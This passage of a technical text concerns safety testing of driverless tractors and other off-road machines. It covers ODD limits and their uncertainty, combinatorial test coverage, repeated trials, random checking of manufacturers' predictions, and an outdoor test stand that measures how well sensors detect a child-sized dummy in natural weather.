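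An earlier experiment provides the evidence that frequencies improve a measurement. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) describe software that classifies pictures of pedestrians, with a developer-reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every combination equal weight produced clearly different figures. Sets based on estimated frequencies came closer to the developer's figure, and adding the dependencies brought them closer still. However, all the test pictures came from the training data, so the experiment shows agreement with the developer, not accuracy on the street. Wiesbrock and Großmann also criticise t-wise coverage, which chooses tests so that all combinations of a few attributes appear, because it ignores how often those combinations occur.

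The trial of the full model was only exploratory. A German railway project built a rudimentary version with tracks, signals, weather and road crossings, drew test cases from it, and used them as prototypes for testing an object detection system in simulators. This showed that engineers can build such a model and turn its output into scenes. Wiesbrock reports no detection rates from the trial, and the approach has not yet been compared with conventional methods. Many of the frequencies in the published example are uniform, and its cars do not slow down before a crossing.

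### Rare conditions that matter most

Drawing tests by how often conditions occur leaves few tests for the rare conditions that worry safety engineers. Suppose low sun, thick dust and a person at the field edge coincide in 0.1% of working time. Among 2,000 random tests, the team can expect two with this combination, and there is roughly a one in seven chance that it gets none. In that case, the tractor could pass even if it fails every time in that situation.

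Some events are so rare that operating logs are unlikely to include them. In January 2018, lightning struck an autonomous haul truck on a ramp, and a tyre exploded. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 260* lists extensive damage to the deck, engine, cab and the cabinet with the autonomy equipment. A model built from a few seasons of logs would probably put the frequency of lightning strikes at zero.

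Wiesbrock recognises that averages can hide a dangerous weakness, and gives the example of detecting people on railway tracks. A system might miss light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in a hundred million, and still meet an average requirement of one in a hundred million. To prevent this, the system must meet the required rate for each group separately. The software fixes the skin colour and samples everything else according to how often it occurs.

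The same remedy works for weather. A team can fix low sun and dust, sample the other attributes by how often their values occur, and run the full number of tests for that combination. It cannot do this for hundreds of combinations, so somebody has to choose which ones to test this way. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest distributing tests according to how often a class occurs and how variable its results are. This helps with difficult conditions, but their formula does not include the harm a failure would cause, which the team has to take from the HARA.

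### When a limit of 50 m is uncertain

Felske and colleagues want sharply defined limits so that engineers can measure how much of the ODD their tests cover. But a limit of 50 m visibility is less exact than it looks. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) explains that both the measured condition and the limit itself are uncertain, and that engineers mostly discuss the uncertainty in the measurement. The paper compares this to driving on a road with too few speed signs, where a better speedometer would not help.

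The limit is uncertain partly because one number cannot fully describe the weather. Rain of the same intensity can weaken a radar signal by very different amounts, depending on drop size. On 20 October 2022, the researchers pointed a laser scanner at three identical targets 16, 53 and 69 m away. In practically the same weather, the signal from one target could rise while the signal from another fell or stayed the same. They suspect that condensation on the sensor or the targets caused one drop in signal that evening. Dust is probably no easier to describe, since grain size varies with the soil.

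Suppose trials show that the tractor's camera needs 50 m of visibility on average, but the figure varies from field to field with a standard deviation of 10 m. The visibility sensor's error has a standard deviation of 5 m. If the two are independent and roughly normal, their combined standard deviation is √(5² + 10²), or about 11 m. At a reading of 60 m, the chance that visibility is too poor for the camera is then about 19%. Treating the 50 m as exact would give about 2%.

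The next table shows how high the reading must be for 95% confidence that the camera can cope. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Sensor error | Uncertainty of the limit | Reading needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit treated as exact | 5 m | 0 m | 58 m |
| Both uncertainties counted | 5 m | 10 m | 68 m |
| Sensor twice as good | 2.5 m | 10 m | 67 m |
| Limit known twice as well | 5 m | 5 m | 62 m |

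A better sensor would hardly help here, but more trials in different kinds of dust would let the tractor work on many more evenings. A team can tell this only if it records both uncertainties.

### Combining expert limits with data

Experts can write limits before the machine exists, give a reason for each, and exclude dangers that no log contains, such as lightning or a child asleep in the straw. But they tend to set one limit per attribute and overlook combinations. A boundary computed from records follows combinations closely and is easy to reproduce, but a new machine does not yet have those records.

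Christensen and colleagues want their method to support experts, not replace them. That seems right, and the most useful result may be the places where the method's boundary differs from the experts' boundary.

| | Inside the computed boundary | Outside the computed boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the expert limits** | Keep, and test | Collect records, test deliberately, or exclude |
| **Outside the expert limits** | Find out why machines worked there | Leave out |

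The lower left cell needs the most care. If farmers often cultivate at 30 m visibility, the experts' limit of 50 m may be too strict for their needs. But if the records come from tractors with drivers, they show only that people can work safely in that much dust. Those drivers may have known from experience where walkers cross the field, or may have stopped to let the dust settle. The limit should stay at 50 m until the team has tested the camera at 30 m.

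## Choosing a feasible number of test cases

Once the team has set the ODD's boundary, it has to choose the concrete scenarios to run inside it. The team gives each attribute a short list of values, such as four levels of light, and each test combines one value from every list. Even a narrow ODD usually allows more combinations than the team can set up on a field, so it has to leave most of them out, and each way of choosing which to leave out misses different failures.

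### Counting the combinations

The number of possible tests is the product of the numbers of values. With *k* attributes, of which attribute *i* has *v*ᵢ values, it is

*N* = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ.

The table below is a constructed example for the cultivating tractor. It roughly follows the earlier narrowing to one implement, gentle slopes, fairly clear air and ground without snow or frost. Here the team also halves the number of soil types but keeps people over 2 m tall in the ODD because nobody can keep them off the field.

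| Attribute | Possible values | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | Six soil types | 6 | 3 |
| Slope | 0–5%, 5–10%, 10–15%, steeper | 4 | 2 |
| Visibility | Under 25 m, 25–50 m, 50–100 m, 100–200 m, over 200 m | 5 | 3 |
| Light | Full daylight, low sun, dusk, night | 4 | 4 |
| Surface | Stubble, loosened soil, frozen ground, thin snow, deep snow | 5 | 2 |
| Implement | Six cultivators | 6 | 1 |
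| Posture | Standing, crouching, sitting, lying | 4 | 4 |
| Person's height | Under 1.2 m, 1.2–1.6 m, 1.6–2 m, over 2 m | 4 | 4 |
| Dust | None, light, dense | 3 | 3 |
| Speed | 4–6, 6–8, 8–10, 10–12 km/h | 4 | 4 |
| **All combinations** | | **2,764,800** | **27,648** |

If a simulator takes a minute for each combination, running every combination takes more than five years before narrowing and 19 days after. A crew that runs 20 tests a day on a real field would still need almost four years for the narrowed set.

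Software engineers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they often settle for t-wise coverage, in which every combination of values of any *t* attributes appears in at least one test. With two-wise coverage, at least one test has a person lying down at dusk and at least one has a person lying down in dense dust, but there may be no test with all three conditions. The method greatly reduces the number of tests because each test covers many small combinations. A test of ten attributes contains 45 pairs of values and 120 triples.

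Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give a lower limit for the size of such a suite. If the attributes are in order from the most values to the fewest, the smallest t-wise suite has at least

*N*ₜ ≥ *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₜ

tests. The *t* attributes with the most values have that many combinations among themselves, and each test can contain only one of these. For three-wise coverage of the tractor, the limit is 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 tests before narrowing and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 after it.

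The real minimum is often somewhat higher. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cockpit with ten on-off switches. The formula gives at least four tests for two-wise coverage, but the smallest suite has six, still far fewer than the 1,024 possible settings. The minimum grows very slowly as switches are added. By a formula quoted in the same paper, ten tests are enough for 126 switches.

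### Why narrowing saves so little in three-wise testing

Narrowing cut the number of all combinations by a factor of 100, but the three-wise minimum by a factor of less than three.

| Coverage | Minimum before narrowing | Minimum after narrowing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-wise | 36 | 16 | 2.3 times |
| Three-wise | 180 | 64 | 2.8 times |
| Four-wise | 900 | 256 | 3.5 times |
| Six-wise | 14,400 | 2,304 | 6.3 times |
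| All combinations | 2,764,800 | 27,648 | 100 times |

The full product multiplies the lengths of all the attribute lists, so shortening any list reduces the total. Going from six cultivators to one divides the total by six, and halving the number of soil types then halves the result. The three-wise minimum depends only on the three longest lists. If the team shortens one of those, the next longest takes its place.

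After narrowing, the longest lists are those for light, posture, and the person's height and speed, which nobody shortened. The team would have to shorten at least two of these four to get below 64 tests. Fixing the soil and the slope at a single value each would not change that minimum. A team that wants a smaller three-wise suite should therefore check how finely it has divided its longest lists before it gives up more working conditions.

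Narrowing does make stronger coverage feasible, since a four-wise suite after narrowing is not much larger than a three-wise suite before it. It also makes simulating every combination practical. Each field test becomes cheaper because the crew no longer has to find deep snow or a 15% slope.

### When one value stands for a whole range

Most of these counts depend on how engineers divide a continuous quantity. Visibility between 50 and 100 m counts as one value in the table, on the assumption that the tractor behaves the same way throughout that range and one test can represent all of it. Testers call such a range an equivalence class. Carmakers widely use the classification tree method, which draws the attributes as branches and divides each into classes. Wiesbrock considers trees too simple for an ODD and prefers ontologies, which also describe how concepts relate.

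Testing one value per class can miss a failure if the machine's behaviour changes within the class. For example, a camera may detect a crouching person at 90 m visibility but miss the same person at 55 m, and a crew that tests only at 90 m will not find the failure. Boundary-value testing reduces this risk by adding tests at the edges of each class, here at 50 and 100 m. These tests are good at catching mistakes close to limits that engineers have set, but they do not catch a change at an unmarked point between them, such as the software switching to another dust-filtering method at 72 m.

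A coarse division can distort the result. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a car approaching a T-junction where a truck blocks the road, and varied the car's speed and the time left before a collision. A coarse grid of 25 simulations put the edge of the safe region up to half a second (about 7 m at 50 km/h) away from where a fine grid of 1,165 simulations put it. The coarse grid showed three large regions but missed a narrow one between them, found at 22 points of the fine grid, where the car could no longer avoid the truck but could still reduce the impact.

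Finer classes require more tests. If the tractor team divided light and posture into eight values each instead of four, the three-wise minimum would rise from 64 to 256. Arab and colleagues suggest using known trends to avoid some of the extra tests. Braking is never easier on a slippery surface than on one with good grip, so a test at the slippery end of a class also covers the rest of it. Detection may not follow such a simple trend, because a tractor with its work lights on might detect a person better in full darkness than at dusk.

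### Leaving out impossible combinations

In the tractor example, dense dust and a visibility of more than 200 m cannot occur together. Excluding this pair removes one in nine combinations and leaves 24,576. The three-wise minimum stays at 64 because it comes from light, posture, height and speed, whose combinations are all possible.

Deleting impossible tests from a suite generated without such exclusions can also remove combinations that can occur. For example, if the only test with a child lying on the ground at dusk also combines dense dust with clear air, deleting it leaves the situation with the child untested. Changing the impossible value by hand can also lose possible combinations. Serra and colleagues report that testers often adapt finished suites in this ad hoc way.

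A better approach is to give the exclusions to the program that builds the suite. Testers call the result a covering array with constraints. Qin and colleagues describe a small software example with three operating systems, three browsers, two network types and two databases. Of the 36 combinations, 34 are valid, because one browser cannot use one of the network types under Linux. Nine tests cover every valid pair. This is the fewest possible, because three operating systems and three browsers form nine pairs, and each test covers only one of them.

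Finding the smallest suite becomes hard once some pairs are excluded. Serra and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This matters little for a tractor, because established tools such as ACTS and PICT can still build suites. These may not be the smallest possible, but a few extra tests do no harm.

A wrong exclusion is the greater danger. If an engineer rules out dust at night because dew usually keeps the soil damp, no test suite will include a dusty night, however high its coverage. Reviewers should therefore see the exclusions along with the coverage figure, which counts only the combinations that remain.

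The order of the tests also matters. Qin and colleagues note that testers who can run only part of a suite should start with the tests most likely to reveal a failure. A cultivation season lasts a few weeks, and rain can end it early, so the tractor team should run its low-sun and dense-dust tests at the first opportunity.

### How many causes have to coincide

A t-wise suite contains a test that triggers each failure requiring *t* or fewer of the listed conditions, provided the chosen values represent their classes. It may miss failures that require more. Choosing *t* is therefore the most important decision in the procedure, but testers of autonomous machines have little to base it on.

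The usual evidence for this kind of testing comes from software. Qin and colleagues summarise studies in which Kuhn and others examined fault reports and found that two-wise testing could have detected more than 70% of faults and three-wise testing about 90%. In a similar study, six-wise testing could have detected nearly all faults. These results are encouraging for programs in which a fault sits in a particular branch of the code, but it is doubtful that they hold for a camera system, because low contrast, an unusual posture and a dirty lens may each remove a little of the picture until too little remains.

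Suppose the tractor fails to detect a child lying on the ground when a low sun shines through dense dust. This failure depends on four attributes: light, dust, posture and height. After narrowing, these have 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 combinations, and a suite of 64 tests can include at most 64 of them. If the dangerous combination is equally likely to be any of the 192, the suite has at best a one in three chance of including it. The team could therefore sell a tractor with this fault even after it passed every test in a complete three-wise suite.

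The obvious response is to raise *t* in simulation. If moving from three-wise to four-wise and then five-wise suites reveals no new kinds of failure, that is a reason to stop, although it doesn't prove that none remain. The team can also collect its own evidence. When a test fails, further tests can isolate the conditions that caused the failure, as Serra and colleagues note. An engineer changes one condition at a time and records how many the failure requires. After a few dozen failures, the team has a distribution of these counts for its own machine and no longer has to rely on one from office software. The record will understate the number of causes, though, because tests are least likely to find failures with many causes.

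No value of *t* helps with an attribute that is missing from the list. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, varied its own tests to include objects beside the path. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, reports that a few traffic cones or a parked car made some vehicles respond far less to a pedestrian or cyclist, although the same vehicles scored well without them. Tests based on a list that leaves out such objects would give complete coverage at any *t* and still miss this weakness.

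Coverage figures can hide gaps in other ways. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging simulated driving tests, combines the coverage of single features and of selected pairs into one weighted score. It includes pairs for the sound reason that driving failures often come from interactions between features. But if both parts have equal weight, a suite that covers every individual value and only 80% of the pairs scores 90%, and the missing fifth may contain all the dangerous pairs. Publishing a list of the missing pairs would be more useful. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work that found that neither equivalence classes nor combinatorial testing offers a systematic way to decide how much coverage is meaningful.

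### How often to repeat each test

Combinatorial testing also assumes that a failure occurs whenever the conditions that cause it are present. That is reasonable for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Outdoors, dust and light change from run to run, so a tractor may detect a person in four runs and miss them in the fifth.

The number of repetitions follows from the formula Kalra and Paddock used for driving distances, with independent trials in place of miles. The machine has to pass every trial.

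| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the tractor must complete 2,995 trials without failing. If it fails once, the team needs about 4,740 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. Doing 2,995 trials for each of the 64 tests in the smallest conceivable three-wise suite would take 191,680 trials, and doing so for all 27,648 combinations would take almost 83 million.

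A rule that allows no failures can also reject good machines. A tractor with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Wiesbrock's test numbers are larger partly to limit this risk.

The trials have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If a crew drives past the same dummy 300 times in one evening, the results mostly apply to that dummy under that evening's conditions. Moving the dummy, changing its clothes and returning in different weather makes the trials more informative, but they no longer repeat the same combination, so the team has to decide which differences to average over.

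Passing a t-wise suite gives little information about the failure rate. If 64 trials drawn at random from real working conditions all succeed, the failure rate is below 4.6% with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't apply to a covering array, because its cases are not drawn at random and include rare conditions far more often than they occur in real work. A team that needs both combination coverage and a failure rate has to run both kinds of test. It can save trials by running many repeats only for the combinations rated most dangerous in the HARA, and running the others a few times.

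### Testing the machine one layer at a time

In 2017, Amersbach and Winner proposed testing the parts of an automated vehicle separately, and in 2019 they calculated how many tests this would save. They studied a motorway driving function in nine logical scenarios. Eight, including lane changes and the approach to a traffic jam, came from PEGASUS, and the ninth reproduced a 2016 Tesla crash in Switzerland. Their list of parameters and values allowed about 10³¹ combinations.

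One approach is to divide the driving function into layers, which include detecting an object, classifying it, predicting where it will go, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. Testers check each layer against its own requirement. For instance, "no avoidable collision" becomes a minimum detection distance and a minimum braking deceleration.

| Coverage | Tests of the whole system | Tests by layer | Reduction |
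|---|---|---|---|
| Three-wise | 6.8 million | 50,000 | About 130 times |
| Ten-wise | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | About 20 times |

Part of the reduction in test cases comes from listing only the conditions that affect the function being tested. The position of the sun affects detection but not the brakes, so testers can leave it out when they test braking. Another part comes from sharing one set of perception tests among similar scenarios. But the shorter lists made the test suites larger when the required coverage was low, and sharing the perception tests made them larger at nine-wise coverage and above.

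The rest of the reduction comes from Amersbach and Winner's assumption that a single layer needs a lower *t* than the whole system, because a simpler system should have simpler failures. They had no data to support this. Lowering *t* by one shrank the suite by about a factor of ten, more than the shorter lists achieved. They knew of software studies in which no failure needed more than six conditions, and assumed that an automated car would need between three-wise and ten-wise coverage. They also chose the parameters and values themselves, and assumed perfectly efficient suites without duplicates. They considered the comparison between the two methods more reliable than the absolute numbers.

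Even the reduced ten-wise suite is too large to run. At one simulated test per second, it would take almost a million years, while the 50,000 three-wise tests would take 14 hours.

The tractor shows the benefit and the main risk of testing detection and braking separately. Suppose that detection depends on visibility, light, surface, posture, height and dust, and braking on soil, slope, surface and speed. Testing every combination then takes 1,152 detection tests and 48 braking tests, or 1,200 in total instead of 27,648. But if speed and slope also affect detection, because driving faster over rough ground shakes the camera more and a slope tilts it, the number of detection tests rises to 9,216. Engineers who overlook these effects would skip the tests that could reveal them. For three-wise coverage, separate testing would save nothing, because the two suites need at least 64 and 24 tests,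 compared with 64 for the whole tractor.

Winner later co-wrote papers on pass and fail criteria for tests of single layers (cited in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, 2020) and on how much coverage is required and feasible (cited in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*). More recent measurements bear on whether the layers can be separated. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues fitted a car with a production-type camera and radar and drove it towards test targets under robot control. As expected, darkness greatly reduced the camera's detection rate and hardly affected the radar. But turning the target slightly, which Euro NCAP had intended as a test of the car's decisions, also made the camera detect it less often at 100 to 150 m and measure its distance wrongly at closer range. Perez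 and colleagues conclude that perception and control cannot be completely separated.

This shows that experienced engineers can assign parameters to layers incorrectly. It does not refute Amersbach and Winner, who allow a parameter to affect several layers and say that everything depends on assigning the parameters correctly. They also left open whether tests of separate layers can fully replace tests of the complete system. Palao and colleagues expect that attributing a result to one module will become harder as carmakers use more AI in decisions as well as perception. If one neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, there may be no layer boundary at which to test.

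Much other research tries to identify critical scenarios and focus testing on them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that testers rank scenarios by danger and search only the top of the ranking, leaving out any that no vehicle could handle. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) groups scenarios to find the critical ones, since often only part of a parameter range is of interest. Ranking works less well for slow machines. A measure based on time to collision would rate a tractor approaching a distant person at 6 km/h as harmless, even though the tractor will run that person over if it never detects them.

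Generative AI now produces many of the scenarios. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies and 10 earlier surveys and found a surge in such methods since 2023. It also found no standard measures for judging the results, and too few scenarios for specific ODDs. A generator can produce useful situations that engineers would not have listed, but it does not help a team decide when it has tested enough.

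### Combining the rules into a minimum set

Classes, edges, combinations and repetition each cover a weakness of the others, so it makes sense to require all of them. Arab and colleagues define a minimum scenario set as the smallest set of tests that meets four conditions:

- Every class combination that the team has chosen to track, which they call a cell, contains a set number of tests.
- Tests lie on both edges of each class, and at any other point where safety is likely to change.
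- The attributes with the most influence have two-wise or three-wise coverage.
- Every known malfunction has tests in the conditions where it would be dangerous.

The last condition covers malfunctions, which the tractor's ten attributes leave out. Arab and colleagues derive the malfunctions from an analysis of unsafe commands. A command can be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too short or too long. The tractor might fail to stop for a person, stop when nobody is there, stop too late, or drive off again too soon. Every combination in the tractor example includes a person, so running all 27,648 tests would not show whether the tractor stops unnecessarily for a heap of straw.

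The engineers build the set by starting with the edges, adding a covering array, and then adding tests for each malfunction, preferably in cells that are still empty. They fill the remaining cells with random tests that give rare conditions more than their natural share, so a condition that occurs a hundredth as often as another gets a tenth as many tests. They stop when they know the success rate in every tracked cell precisely enough. This procedure is practical, but it does not guarantee the smallest set.

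The required precision soon determines the size. For planning, Arab and colleagues use a cautious formula for the number of tests per cell:

*n* ≥ ln(2 / *δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the permitted error in the success rate and *δ* is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With both at 5%, each cell needs 738 tests. Arab and colleagues apply this result to every cell, but the inequality behind it applies to one cell at a time. To keep the risk at 5% across 64 cells, the team would need 1,570 tests in each, or about 100,000 in total. The team should therefore track few cells or accept rough estimates for most cells.

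The definition limits the covering array to pairs and triples, so the tests could still miss a child lying down in low sun and dust, unless an engineer had made that combination a tracked cell. In their case study, Arab and colleagues ran complete grids of simulations instead of building a minimum set, so the number of tests the method saves is still unknown.

### Checking the manufacturer's predictions at random

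An outside tester can run even fewer tests than a manufacturer. Euro NCAP used to test cars at a few fixed points, and Palao and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers could optimise their systems for those points. For a car approaching a braking car from behind, the old procedure had four cases, while the 2026 version has eleven speed combinations and seven impact positions.

Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), a laboratory tests only a few cells of the grid, drawn at random. The manufacturer first predicts the result in every cell. For most scenarios, Euro NCAP then draws three cells from the standard range and two from a more demanding range, leaving out cells where the manufacturer has predicted failure. It also picks one small variation at random, such as a slightly faster pedestrian, and applies it to the standard-range tests if the manufacturer has claimed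 that the car can cope with it.

The score depends on how many predictions are correct and what supports them. If three out of five tests in the standard range match, the manufacturer keeps 60% of the points for that range if it based its predictions on approved simulations, but gets none if it merely stated them. ANCAP, the corresponding programme for Australia and New Zealand, uses a similar method when it tests how badly the front of a car would injure a pedestrian, and corrects the overall prediction according to the sample.

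Random selection makes it risky for a manufacturer to exaggerate its predictions throughout the grid, but it seldom exposes a single wrong prediction. Suppose a grid has 18 cells, each equally likely to be selected, and the laboratory tests three. If half of the predictions are wrong, the tests have a 90% chance of revealing at least one error. If only two are wrong, the chance is 31%. Retests make detection less likely. When a car misses its prediction in a test without an added variation, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. Under this rule, a car that fails one run in five in that cell would pass about 93% of the time.

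The method is also weakest in the conditions that matter most on a farm. Euro NCAP does not routinely test rain, fog or low sun on the track, and relies on manufacturers' own road data for them. Palao and colleagues admit that this part of the rating is not fully independent. The tests apply only one variation at a time, so they will not reveal a failure that needs two. Partial scores make sense for the cars Euro NCAP rates because they have a driver who can still brake, but getting two out of three predictions about detecting people right would not justify approving a driverless tractor.

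A tractor maker could still use the same idea under stricter rules. It could simulate all 24,576 combinations, record the predicted result for each, and let an independent laboratory draw 59 of them at random for field tests. If all 59 results match the predictions, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the predictions are wrong. This calculation applies the zero-failure formula to the simulator instead of the tractor.

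However, 5% of 24,576 is still more than 1,200 combinations. Fewer than 100 combinations have a child lying in dense dust at low sun, so the 5% could include all of them. The laboratory should therefore deliberately choose some further tests from the combinations rated most dangerous in the HARA. It will also have to wait for the weather, because a crew cannot arrange dense dust and low sun for the day the draw requires them.

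## Testing person detection in outdoor conditions

The safety of a driverless off-road machine depends mostly on detecting a person in its way early enough to stop. To test this, a team needs the rain, fog or dust that its test cases specify, and it can either wait for these conditions or produce them artificially. Waiting means the team can't schedule the weather or repeat it on demand. Sprinklers solve that problem for rain, but their drops may not affect a sensor as natural rain does. Researchers in Osnabrück, in north-west Germany, chose to wait for natural weather and built a test stand that runs day and night on a farm.

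### A test stand that waits for the weather

*Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021) describes the stand, which belongs to the Agro-Safety project. The University of Applied Sciences Osnabrück worked on the project with the Technical University of Berlin, the inspection body TÜV and the machinery maker Strautmann. Strautmann had developed a driverless feed mixer with a top speed of 2 m/s (about 7 km/h), but could not buy a suitable sensor for detecting people outdoors. The stand is between a silo and a cultivated field, so silage particles and summer dust can reach the sensors, as can rain and fog.

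Eight manufacturers supplied 15 sensor systems: four laser scanners, three radars, six ultrasonic sensors, a stereo camera and a time-of-flight camera, which measures how long the light it emits takes to return. Each manufacturer adjusted its own systems so that wrong settings would not distort the comparison. Sensors of the same type can interfere with each other, so the researchers divided the 15 systems into three groups and tested one group at a time.

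On a concrete base, one motorised frame moves the sensors at up to 2 m/s and another moves a dummy at up to 2.3 m/s. Together they can test an area 5.75 m long and 5.5 m wide in front of a sensor. That is enough for the feed mixer, which would stop within 2.7 m, given the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for a tractor. A tractor travelling at 20 km/h needs about 11 m to stop, so its maker would want a larger stand.

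The dummy is a modified version of the child pedestrian in Euro NCAP's car tests and represents a six- or seven-year-old. Its usual clothes reflect 40–60% of near-infrared light, which many laser scanners use. Those values suit tests of driver assistance, in which a human can still brake. The standard for driverless industrial trucks requires a target that reflects only 2–6%, so the researchers dressed the dummy in black cotton that reflects less than 2%. They expected the cotton to deteriorate outdoors and planned to keep measuring it. The dummy returned a weaker radar echo than an adult man, as expected for a child, and the new clothes made no significant difference to the echo.

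The dummy moves at 2.3 m/s, which is less of a worst case than its clothes because a five-year-old can run at 3.5 m/s. Meltebrink and colleagues chose 2.3 m/s because it is slightly above the speed of the fastest pedestrian in the Euro NCAP tests and covers more than 80% of pedestrian speeds in a Japanese study.

The dummy stands in front of the stationary sensors in one scenario and zigzags past them in another. In two more, both the sensors and the dummy move. The researchers left out a scenario with moving sensors and a standing dummy, partly because the weather may change during a long test. A run starts every three hours, and also whenever the instruments register conditions such as rain or fog. Without these extra starts, a 20-minute shower would have only a one in nine chance of coinciding with a scheduled run.

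### Detection areas in different weather

The manufacturer sets an area in which its sensor should signal any object, and the test stand checks whether the sensor covers that area. Every six milliseconds, the stand stores the dummy's position relative to the sensor and whether the sensor is signalling an object. Software then draws an outline around the positions with a signal and cuts out those without one. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, call the result a real environment detection area. It shows where the sensor signalled an object in the weather during the test.

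Engineers can overlay the areas from different kinds of weather to see which part they share. If a sensor misses the dummy inside its area in thick fog, they can exclude thick fog from the ODD or add a second sensor that works in it.

The stand recorded at least eight runs a day on 250 days, with three scenarios in each run, giving more than 6,000 measurements for each of the 15 systems. The published examples come mainly from one laser scanner. Its measured area matched the set area less well with a reaction time of 320 ms than with 80 ms in the same weather. At 2.3 m/s, the dummy moves 74 cm in 320 ms and 18 cm in 80 ms.

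In fog with visibility below 200 m, the scanner's measured area became much larger than the set area. The scanner signalled an object while the dummy was still outside the set area, and Meltebrink and colleagues conclude that it was also detecting disturbances from the fog. Its output is only "object" or "no object", so a signal in fog doesn't prove that it detected the dummy. A machine with this scanner would stop, which is safe, but it would also stop when nobody was there.

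On a dark, windless night with visibility of 888 m and humidity of 94%, the same scanner's detection area was clearly smaller than the set area and had a gap in it. One such night is not enough to tell whether the mist, the damp or something else was responsible. Tests in natural weather generally have this weakness because conditions tend to occur together.

The size of an area can also mislead. A radar and a stereo camera each covered 20 m², but the radar's area consisted of separate patches with gaps, and the camera's was in one piece. The researchers distinguish the two with a measure of compactness that legal scholars devised against the manipulation of electoral districts:

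compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle scores 1. The camera scored 0.82, which implies a perimeter of about 18 m, and the radar scored 0.16, which implies about 40 m.

Even 250 days of testing leave most combinations of conditions untested. Meltebrink and colleagues divide rain into 7 classes, visibility into 8, wind into 13, brightness into 5 and humidity into 3, which gives 10,920 combinations. Many of these cannot occur, but about 2,000 runs could cover less than a fifth of the total even if every run had a different combination. They cover far fewer because common weather conditions recur. The researchers accepted from the start that one year would miss some extremes, and suggested using the stand in a climate chamber to fill the gaps.

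### Turning detections into scores

The researchers also summarised each measurement in percentages, but their published example does not fit their formulas. Inside the set area, the shares of positions with and without a signal should add up to 100%, but they add up to 103.9%. In *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems*, Komesker, Meltebrink and colleagues (2024) developed the method further and defined three new scores.

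The researchers first correct for the sensor's delay. If the sensor takes time *t* to respond, a dummy approaching at speed *v* is already *v* × *t* inside the area when the signal comes, so they shift the edge of the expected area by this distance. They also ignore positions close to the edge, where the dummy's irregular shape makes it unclear whether it is inside. The correction avoids counting the delay as a detection error, but the machine still travels while the sensor is responding. At 25 km/h and with a delay of one second, it covers almost 7 m, so engineers have to make the detection area that much longer.

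Each remaining position then falls into one of four groups. Komesker and colleagues illustrate the scores with invented data, and the following counts reproduce their results.

| | Dummy inside the expected area | Dummy outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 76 correct detections | 15 false detections |
| No signal | 14 misses | 151 correct non-detections |

The reliability score is the share of positions inside the area at which the sensor gave a signal:

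reliability = 76 / (76 + 14) = 84.4%

The availability score is the share of positions outside the area at which the sensor correctly gave no detection, here 151 / (151 + 15) = 91.0%. The usability score is the share of all positions that the sensor got right, here 227 / 256 = 88.7%.

Komesker and colleagues include availability because owners may bypass a sensor that keeps stopping the machine for no reason. They would put reliability first for a driverless machine, but high availability might be better for a system that only assists a driver. The usability score is the least helpful of the three, because a sensor that never signalled anything would still score 65% in this example, where most of the positions are outside the area.

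The reliability score has a weakness too, because it counts positions instead of approaches. Suppose that on every approach, one sensor misses the dummy for the first sixth of its path through the area and then detects it. A second sensor detects the dummy immediately on five approaches and misses it completely on the sixth. Both sensors score 83%. Engineers could make up for the first sensor's delay with a longer detection area, but a machine with the second might run over one child in six. They should also count the approaches on which the sensor detected the dummy early enough to stop.

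Komesker and colleagues propose that standards set a minimum score for each level of safety, and mention a reliability above 90% as a possible example. Such a limit would be hard to interpret unless it also covered whole approaches. They also want a standard description of critical situations, and suggest the ODD as a model. Five of the six researchers worked for the sensor manufacturer SICK, and the paper contains no new measurements.

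### Rain that a crew can switch on

Meltebrink and colleagues criticise climate chambers for reproducing single weather conditions rather than realistic combinations. But artificial weather lets a crew repeat the same manoeuvre in similar rain, change one setting and try again.

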